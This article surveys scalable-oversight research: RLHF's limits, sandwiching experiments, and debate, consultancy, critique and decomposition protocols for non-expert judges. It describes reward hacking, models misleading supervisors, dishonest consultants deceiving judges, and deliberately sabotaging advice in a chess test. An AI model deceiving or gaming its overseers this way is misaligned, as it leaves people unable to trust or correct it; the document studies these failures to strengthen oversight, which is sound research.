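# Sandwiching, self-enhancement and weak-to-strong generalisation: three approaches to supervising AI models that exceed their supervisors

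## Why stronger models are hard to supervise, and three ways to get a training signal

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model on tasks where correct behaviour is too expensive or too hard for the supervisor to judge directly. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train language models partly on judgements of their outputs, and those judgements stop being useful when the judge can't tell a good output from a bad one. A patient reading a diagnosis has this difficulty, and so does a manager reading code that nobody on the team could have written. Three groups of methods try to provide a usable training signal anyway. The first relies on a non-expert with a model's help, the second on the model's own judgements, and the third on labels from a weaker model.

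### How human feedback trains a model

A large language model first learns to predict text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to give good answers. Developers commonly teach it to give good answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model for this because people could never read everything the language model writes during training.

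In the usual formulation the reward model gives each output a single number r, and the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 for A means the judge picks A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only through the judge's choices.

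Judges' mistakes do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose that judges see one right and one wrong answer, pick the right one 60% of the time, and err at random. The reward model then learns to score right answers about 0.4 higher than wrong ones, a small but correct difference that more comparisons estimate more precisely. Now suppose that in some field the wrong answers sound more confident, and judges who cannot check them pick the wrong one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score wrong answers higher, and more comparisons only reinforce the error. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), expect something like the second case for advanced systems, with feedback whose biases are hard to model and correct because their nature is unknown.

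A model trained on such scores is liable to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the supervision signal (the labels, rewards, preferences or critiques that indicate which outputs are better) without doing what its designers intended. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulated environment instead of doing what the user intended. An engineer who spots the bug can fix it, but a judge who cannot tell sound medical advice from well-written medical advice will not notice the problem.

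More careful judges would help to some extent. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste, inattention or carelessness as tractable, though they add that paid evaluators increasingly hand the work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of collecting human judgement. But they class it as a fundamental problem that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. Leike describes the same worry in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks that models can do rises with AI progress, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not, and he expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the first overtakes the second.

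### From costly judgements to impossible ones

The 2016 account of the problem was mostly about how much time and effort evaluation takes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently" during training. In one of their examples, the true objective of an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training example, so training relies on easier checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass the visible-dirt check by sweeping the dirt under a rug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

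That remedy assumes that people can carry out the true evaluation at least some of the time. Later definitions don't make this assumption. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, even when models know things that people don't or try to mislead them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise describes tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. People may be unable to provide even a few true evaluations for such tasks.

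Cost also remains a problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the favourable assumption that people, with enough assistance, can judge whether any single action of a powerful model is acceptable. Even then, judging every action would cost too much, and occasional checks could miss rare but serious failures. Developers therefore increasingly delegate the judging to cheaper AI systems, which are less accurate than careful oversight and typically weaker than the models they judge. This means weak models are likely to supervise stronger ones even when a better judge exists.

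### Tasks with a mechanical check and tasks without one

A model can far exceed every human at a task without being hard to supervise. *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) contrasts AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that the best players could not even recognise as good, but it could be trained without their judgement because a computer can apply the rules of Go to determine who won. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it might give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Unlike playing Go, giving health advice is what Cotra calls a "fuzzy" task, one for which no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule provides an adequate training signal.

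Supervising a model is hard when checking its answers requires someone to understand them. The size of the model's lead over people cannot be the cause. AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of people than GPT-3 was, but it was easier to supervise because the rules of Go determine who wins. Software can be checked, at least in part, with unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result). Mathematical proofs in a formal language can also be checked without relying on someone's understanding, but there is no such check for deciding which experiment is worth a year's work.

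Mathematics has recently become much easier to check. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as an example of a task beyond human supervision. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small piece of Lean's code, the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms, and it can do so for a proof far too long for any person to check (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

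A day later the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 printed in full in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the result. Human judgement played only a small part. Experts had to confirm that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had to follow the argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting the proof before mastering the mathematics around it. Kim and colleagues' example of an unsupervisable task could therefore be supervised very well with a computer program.

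Mechanical checks also have weaknesses. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to test, and the agent that exploited a simulator bug was also cheating a mechanical signal. To guard against such problems, the Lean and Mathlib groups used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's library matched the standard statement exactly, and they ran the proof checkers on an inert export so that malicious code in the source could not interfere. Even then, the check shows only whether the proof is valid. Mathematicians still have to judge which of its ideas are new and what they explain, and those questions are fuzzy.

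Commentators disagree about how far this success extends beyond mathematics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not carry far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. A model could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Neither view provides a way to check answers on the fuzzy tasks. People may remain competent judges of those tasks for some time if Understanding AI's conjecture is right, but if the ability does carry over, models will surpass their judges on tasks that no proof checker can verify.

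### Capability, alignment and elicitation

Cotra saw that GPT-3 was capable of giving better health advice than she could get it to give. By default, it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might, regardless of how much medicine it had learned. Bowman and colleagues use this gap to define two terms. A model is capable of a task if it would perform well after a small to moderate intervention that uses a moderate amount of high-quality data, such as fine-tuning (a short further round of training) or few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt). An intervention that small could hardly teach the task from scratch, so its success suggests that the model already had most of the skill. A model is misaligned on a task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

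This thin notion of misalignment covers both a model that imitates bad advice from the internet and one that withholds good advice on purpose, although the two would need quite different treatment. It is also hard to apply to tasks beyond every expert. To show that a model is capable of a task, researchers need high-quality examples of it, and nobody can write them for such tasks. Researchers then have to infer the model's capability from easier tasks.

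Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, rather than teaching it something new. It can succeed with a much poorer training signal than teaching can, which makes it plausible to supervise a model stronger than its supervisor. Someone who speaks no French cannot teach it, but can ask a translator for French instead of German. Similarly, a supervisor who knows little medicine might still steer a model towards the careful, evidence-based answers it can already produce and away from its imitations of online chatter.

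All three groups of methods depend on abilities the supervised model already has. A layperson cannot supply medical knowledge that the model lacks, a model that grades its own answers learns no outside facts from the grading, and a weaker model's labels contain at most what the weaker model knows. If the supervised model ends up better than its supervisor, most of the difference has to come from the model itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reflects this in its subtitle, "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision". An outside source of information, such as a source document or a proof checker, reduces this dependence. Without one, none of these methods can be expected to produce a skill the model lacks.

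### Three sources for the signal

HyunJin Kim, a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia and Sungkyunkwan University, and colleagues divide the methods into three groups by where the supervision signal comes from. In sandwiching, it comes from non-experts who use a model's help to oversee a task beyond their own ability. The result is scored by experts or against held-back answers. In self-enhancement, the signal comes from the model itself or from models of similar ability, for instance when they criticise and rank outputs. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a more capable model learns from training examples labelled by a less capable one. The aim is for the more capable model to outperform its teacher.

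The first version of the survey *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) listed four methods: weak-to-strong generalisation, sandwiching, debate (two AI systems argue before a judge) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (a model replaces the people who compare outputs). The June 2026 revision names the three paradigms instead, then examines their limits.

Other surveys classify these approaches differently, and they mostly disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalisation is a form of scalable oversight. Ji and colleagues, in *AI Alignment* (2023), separate the two and present weak-to-strong generalisation as an answer to what to do when no scalable supervision signal is available. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also separates them, and adds evaluation as its own research problem. *Weak-to-Strong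 Generalization* itself lists scalable oversight as a different technique, alongside RLHF and adversarial training. These works use "scalable oversight" for efforts to improve the signal, which excludes weak-to-strong methods because they accept a poor signal and rely on the student to generalise beyond its errors. Weak-to-strong methods clearly belong if the term covers any supervision of tasks that the supervisor cannot judge. The dispute is largely about terminology, but it reflects a real difference in whether the improvement is meant to come from the signal or the student.

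Kim and colleagues' scheme also groups two ways of training a model, self-enhancement and weak-to-strong generalisation, with sandwiching, which began as a way of testing oversight methods. Cotra proposed sandwiching for models that know more than a typical person but less than an expert. Bowman and colleagues consider it suitable for testing any oversight technique, from debate to plain conversation with a chatbot. In their own experiment, participants could only talk to the model, not train it. A good result in a sandwiching experiment is therefore evidence about the technique the non-experts used, and turning their answers into training data for the model is a further step.

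## Sandwiching: testing oversight between a non-expert and an expert

If a model knows more than every expert, nobody can check whether a technique for overseeing it has worked. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by using a model that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, as everyone will have to if models surpass all experts, but the experts can still find the non-experts' mistakes.

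Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models*. She presented it as a step beyond Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who had used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posters had written, but the workers who gave the feedback could still tell a good summary from a bad one. Cotra wanted projects in which the model also surpassed the people judging it.

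In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a coding model to solve simple puzzles, and people who can't code then try to train one that performs as well. In another, people fluent in English and French train a translation model, and people who know only one of the languages try to do as well with a dictionary. The experts' version is a benchmark because it shows how the model performs under good supervision. If the non-experts' version performs equally well, their technique has made up for the expertise they lack. Cotra expected such techniques to combine several kinds of help, such as models that explain technical terms and procedures for splitting a problem among many people.

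### Roles and loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles. The expert evaluators have everything they need to judge the model's work and try in good faith to judge it well. The model has most or all of the skill the task requires, but it performs clearly worse than the experts when simply asked to do the task. The non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they can neither do it nor tell whether the model has done it. The non-experts have to get reliable work from the model and have justified confidence that the work is reliable.

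In what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways of aligning the model, without anyone telling them whether they are right, until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts then examine the model and compare it with one aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

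In a test on medical advice, for example, people without medical training might ask a model the same question in many different ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They cannot ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians grade the advice after the non-experts finish.

The experiment would show little without this ban on expert input. If the training data included a few hundred expert labels, the researchers couldn't tell whether the technique or the labels had produced the improvement, and no such labels will exist for tasks that no expert can do. The ban doesn't cover the thousands of medical papers the model may have learned from, because the non-experts are trying to extract that knowledge.

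Independent experts can also catch answers that only look good. If a project trains a model on non-experts' approval and then measures success by that same approval, its results will look impressive even if the model has only learned to please people who can't check its answers. One commenter on Cotra's post expected such projects to be useless at best, and found sandwiching the most promising part of her proposal because it guards against this problem.

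Some expert knowledge can still leak in through the outer loop. Every time the experts score a model, the researchers learn which version of their technique works on that task, and after many rounds they may have fitted the technique to the task's quirks. Bowman and colleagues therefore set the whole programme the stricter goal of finding a technique that works on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. Cotra adds that the procedure should not rely on the researchers' own understanding of the subject, and that people should not have to do much more supervising if the model becomes ten or a hundred times bigger.

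### Which tasks are suitable

A task is suitable for sandwiching only if someone can score the result reliably, using expert judgement or an answer key, and the model can do better than the non-experts. Researchers can test the second condition by training a copy of the model on the true answers, although this may be expensive. If the copy still does badly, the model probably lacks the ability, in which case better oversight won't help.

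Simple methods, such as training on the non-experts' unaided labels, must also leave room for improvement. Otherwise the experiment cannot show whether a new technique helps. Ideally the shortfall comes from the poor labels and not from the model's lack of ability. One sign of this is that larger models do no better than smaller ones when both learn from those labels. Finally, the researchers need a technique, preferably a simple one, that they have some reason to expect will work.

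These conditions favour tasks with an answer key, which are the easiest to score, whereas Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks. Long answers in economics or physics are closer to what Cotra had in mind, but experts have to read and grade every one.

Sandwiching also requires good reason to think the experts are right. A reviewer who later commented under Cotra's essay points out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, but doubts that sandwiching can address the ethical difficulties of building AI that does good things. If a panel of supposed moral experts disagrees with the non-experts about abortion, the two groups may simply hold different values, so a technique that brings the non-experts' model into line with the panel hasn't obviously corrected any error.

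### Making a non-expert

In 2021 it was easy to find experts who were clearly better than the available models. Models now match or exceed experts on many tasks, so researchers often can't find anyone to fill the expert's role in a sandwiching experiment. One way round this is to choose a reading task that ordinary people can do well with the whole text and plenty of time, and then make the participants non-experts by withholding either the text or the time. Someone who has both can supply the correct answers without rare expertise.

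One way to withhold information would be to give a model a document that nearly fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, while showing each human labeller only short snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The questions would require combining several parts of the document, so that no single snippet could settle them. To help the labellers, the researchers might train one model to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, a second to find the snippet that best supports a given answer, and a third to choose the answer with the best support. This could fail if a snippet is misleading out of context, or if nobody can see why one passage matters without having read another.

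Such handicaps are convenient but somewhat artificial. A hurried reader lacks facts that they would understand if they saw them, whereas a layperson reading a physics paper may lack the concepts and would gain little from more time. The hurried reader can also check a model's claim by looking up the passage it cites. Techniques that depend on such checks may work well in these experiments but poorly for someone who cannot understand the evidence.

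### Artificial sandwiching

Experiments with people are slow, and the outer loop requires many of them. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model replaces the non-expert human and tries to get good answers from a stronger one. An experiment that takes a week with human participants might take an hour with models. Researchers can compare many versions of a technique and discard the bad ones before recruiting anyone. Samuel Bowman's group was working on artificial sandwiching by 2022.

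The approach needs a strong model that is unreliable in a way that tests oversight. If the strong model answers as well as it can, the weak model can copy its answers, and researchers learn little about oversight. Debate automatically provides some unreliability because one debater has to defend a wrong answer, but this helps only with techniques that set models against each other.

A proposed chess experiment shows how hard it is to add unreliability by hand. A weak chess program plays against itself and can get advice from a strong program. Some fraction of the time, the researchers make the strong program recommend either a random move or a move chosen to lose the game in a way that only a good player would notice. They then retrain the weak program on the resulting games and measure how much it has improved. The result is easy to interpret because the researchers control exactly how bad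 the advice is. With random moves, however, the weak program is just learning from a noisy signal, and it isn't clear that this has much to do with alignment. Moves chosen to lose are closer to what alignment researchers worry about.

The chess programs also start with the same definition of winning. By contrast, someone who asks a model for an essay has to convey what they want, and the model may misunderstand them even if it writes far better than they do. One suggested remedy is to give the weak model a goal in a hidden prompt and see whether it can get the strong model to pursue that goal. But the weak model's mistakes may still differ from a person's. A technique that works for a small language model might fail for people who tire, skim or trust a fluent answer, so researchers would still have to confirm any promising result with human participants.

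### The first test

Few researchers took up the proposal at first. A reviewer commenting on Cotra's essay 20 months later found little sandwiching work, although many people were by then fine-tuning models with human feedback. The reviewer suspected that deliberately handicapping a model to gain understanding had less appeal.

Bowman and colleagues carried out the first test in 2022. They wanted to know whether any existing task fits the design, meaning that careful people do poorly on it alone but much better with a model's help. The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained with RLHF to be helpful. They chose two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Participants had no time limit on it, but they lacked the specialised knowledge that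 many of the questions require. QuALITY tests the understanding of texts of about 5,000 words, mostly short stories, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes for each question, so they lacked the time to read the text properly.

The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without the assistant, web search or any other outside resource. In the assisted part, they could ask the assistant anything in a chat window. They could also reset the conversation, which removed the earlier exchange from the model's context but left it visible to the participant. The instructions recommended resets because the assistant tended not to contradict itself and to build on its own mistakes. For every question, participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels,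 from 25% (a guess) to certainty.

For comparison, the researchers tested the model alone in several ways. They asked it each question directly, and on MMLU they also showed it five solved examples first. In the strongest version, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the best attempt, and the model then answered based on that attempt. On MMLU, this version also included the five solved examples.

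The group votes in the table combine the answers of four participants, weighted by confidence. Calibration error (lower is better) is the average difference, in percentage points, between the confidence in an answer and how often answers at that confidence level were right.

| | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy (%) | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted person, average | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
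| Unassisted group vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| Person with model, average | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| Group vote with model | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

With the assistant, participants scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than they did alone, and about 10 points higher than the best version of the model on each task. With only 100 questions, the choice of questions could shift the participants' average by around four points (one standard error), so a 10-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in that choice. However, four people per task are too few to say much about people in general.

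The comparison with experts is rougher. The 90.0 for MMLU is its creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score. The 93.5 for QuALITY comes from people who answered without the time limit.

On MMLU, four unassisted people voting together scored 66.0%, slightly more than the best version of the model. The model was more capable than a typical participant but not clearly more capable than four of them combined, so the test barely qualifies as sandwiching if the group counts as the supervisor. On QuALITY, however, the best version of the model led the unassisted group by 17 points.

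### How participants got better answers

Bowman and colleagues read the conversations and the participants' notes to find out what had helped. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many found it useful to ask for definitions and specific facts before giving the assistant the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions in the answers. On average, participants reset the conversation twice per MMLU question.

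One of the conversations printed in full concerns the terms of a land sale. The participant asked what kind of restriction the deed contained, and later asked the assistant to define several of the legal terms in the options. The participant gave it the scenario with all four options only after another reset. The assistant then chose the type of restriction its earlier answers had pointed to, which was the correct answer. The participant did not need to know property law to notice that the answers agreed.

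QuALITY participants had better ways of checking the assistant's answers. They asked it to quote the passage containing the answer, then searched the story for the quotation. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive word they could search for. The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, and tended to invent details when answering them.

This difference may explain the calibration results. Help from the model reduced individual participants' calibration error from 17 to 7 on QuALITY but doubled it from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. They had no text to check the assistant's facts against, and the assistant could give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this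 is only a plausible explanation.

Voting made overconfidence worse. The voting formula multiplies the probabilities that the participants assign to each option. Someone who gives option B 60% implicitly gives each of the other three about 13%, and someone who chooses 25% has no influence on the result. Multiplying is sound if people make their mistakes independently, but all four participants had consulted the same model. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the assisted group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers therefore had 99% confidence. On QuALITY, the vote reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

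### Where the test departed from the design

The participants could talk to the model but not train it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as informative as success in the full design, because it shows that a person and a model together can reliably use the information the model contains. Their answers could then serve as training data. This argument is weaker when many of the answers are wrong. Individual participants using the model got about a quarter of the questions wrong, in some cases because they believed plausible falsehoods. A model trained on such answers could learn the same falsehoods.

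The interface revealed the correct answer after each question to encourage participants to experiment and discover which strategies worked. Real supervisors of a superhuman model would not have this feedback, and deciding when a method is reliable enough to use is one of the hardest parts of their job. The feedback probably had a modest effect on the scores. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, and participants did the unassisted questions last, so any practice would have narrowed the measured benefit of assistance. But these figures can't show how much participants learned from their first few answers.

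The removal of two participants is harder to assess. One person scored 84% on MMLU without help, while the other four averaged 57%. Another scored 89% on QuALITY, while the others averaged 49%. Both beat the best version of the model. The researchers could not rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding them fits the design, since neither was a non-expert relative to this model. But it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help, which makes it harder to observe cases where assistance does no good.

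The tasks were favourable too. Multiple-choice questions have clear answers, and many appear on the web, so the model had probably learned to answer similar ones in training. Participants also relied on plain chat, so they would have missed any knowledge the model had but did not express when asked.

One participant followed the recommended procedure and was still misled. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 study by Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant asked the assistant for background, then tested two of the options as true-or-false questions in fresh conversations. The assistant rejected "laissez-faire", saying that the democratic group had been the most productive, and then rejected "authoritarian" as well. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

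The assistant's answers contradicted each other, which was a warning sign. It first said that authoritarian leadership had moderate results and laissez-faire leadership was the least productive, but in the next conversation it ranked authoritarian leadership last. Someone who knew the study would not have needed this clue. The participant either missed the contradiction or did not think it important, and neither answer ranked authoritarian leadership first.

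### The business owner and the lawyer

The commenter who had praised sandwiching also thought it would be very hard, and gave an 80% probability that a solution that works across domains would require major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that attempts to solve it might lead to such progress. She added that researchers had made little effort so far, so nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

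The commenter answered that people have been working on something very similar for centuries. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but doesn't know the law, while a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The owner corresponds to the non-expert, the lawyer to the model, and an owner who also knows contract law to the expert. In the commenter's view, such an owner usually ends up with a much better contract. Similarly, a product designer who can code does better than one who has to rely on an engineer, and a customer who understands mortgages does better than one advised by a well-meaning salesman. In each example, both people have information that the other doesn't know how to ask for, even though neither is trying to deceive the other.

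Another participant in the discussion suggested that the owner could do as well as the expert after a year studying the relevant law. That would cost too much in ordinary business, but a very large team of people or models, each working on a small part of the problem, might achieve something equivalent. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. If she had many copies of herself, she could send one to examine safety in a neighbourhood and another to examine prices there. Other copies could combine the findings into a judgement of each neighbourhood, then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. The commenter observed that this assumes problems can be split up. Cotra agreed, and specified that it must be possible to split the question of how good the AI's proposed action is into manageable parts.

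Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how easily a judgement can be split into parts that people can assess separately. Choosing a house is easy to split because someone can look up prices in one district without knowing anything about another. Reviewing a contract is harder to split because a limit on liability may be harmless by itself but ruinous in combination with a termination clause 20 pages later. Two people who each read only one of these clauses may both approve.

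Bowman and colleagues' participants had some advantages over the business owner. They routinely cleared the model's memory and asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed, which a client can't do with a lawyer. They outperformed both the model and their unassisted selves. Their combined vote on MMLU was still 12 points below the estimate for experts, even though each question came with four options and one correct answer, a list that a client negotiating a contract doesn't have.

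## What helps a non-expert judge a stronger model

Bowman and colleagues gave their participants a chat window and some advice, and left each person to work out how to question the model. An oversight protocol instead sets a fixed procedure for using a model's help to reach a judgement. Researchers have tried four main kinds: consultancy, debate, critique and decomposition. The judges were humans in some tests and weaker models in others. The results vary widely, partly because the judges differed in what they lacked and partly because some already knew the model's answer.

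### Four protocols

In consultancy, a single adviser who has information the judge lacks argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions until the judge decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human feedback. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In a later variant, open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always believes it scores exactly as well as the model. In both versions, the judge has to spot false arguments without help from a second expert.

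Debate adds a second adviser with the same information, who argues for the other answer. Both write opening statements without seeing each other's, then respond over several rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so debate should work if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the opponent points it out, but doesn't have to find it alone.

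In critique, a model looks for errors in a single answer, which it or another model wrote. The judge sees the answer together with the objections, and nobody has to defend a rival answer. The judge must be able to check each objection, because critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

Decomposition changes the questions the judge answers rather than the advice the judge receives. A model or a person splits the task into smaller questions, the judge answers the ones they can, and a model combines the answers into a verdict. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole task, as long as the smaller answers are reliable and together settle the larger question. Cotra and her critic disagreed about this condition when discussing the business owner's contract.

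### Early experiments with readers

Most early experiments with people used QuALITY, the questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used, and the first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The 194 crowdworkers who chose between the two answers could consult the story for 90 seconds. They did better with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

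The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

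Michael and colleagues found the following year that debate helped. They gave the judge no direct access to the story and recruited skilled debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge short verified quotations, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had a strong reason to present.

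When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, judges were about equally accurate with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between models by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. People who judged these debates without seeing the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with model judges, selecting for persuasiveness made judges of debates more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more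 from it than the opponent did. But it made judges of consultancies less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks that combine text with images, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue.

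### Missing information and missing skill

Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story, if only briefly, while the judges in the two more successful studies never saw it. This probably explains much of the difference in results. A judge who hasn't seen the story learns something from every true quotation, and opposed debaters have reason to find the quotations that matter. A judge who already has the story and well-chosen excerpts learns less from the arguments. The debaters also interacted more in the later studies, which may also explain some of the difference. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better.

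Someone supervising a very capable model may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Elasky and colleagues tested this case with models as judges, using competitive-programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a stronger model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In open consultancy, the stronger model argued for its solution. In their version of debate, a critic also agreed or disagreed with it. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

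The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through a counterexample. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's disagreement rather than checking it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also involved the most capable models.

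Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported some flaws that weren't there. According to Elasky and colleagues, the 2022 study found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Whether critique keeps up with more capable models therefore depends on which of these two abilities grows faster.

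### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on judges who already had opinions about the topic, either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, though the benefit was larger for the mainstream group. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

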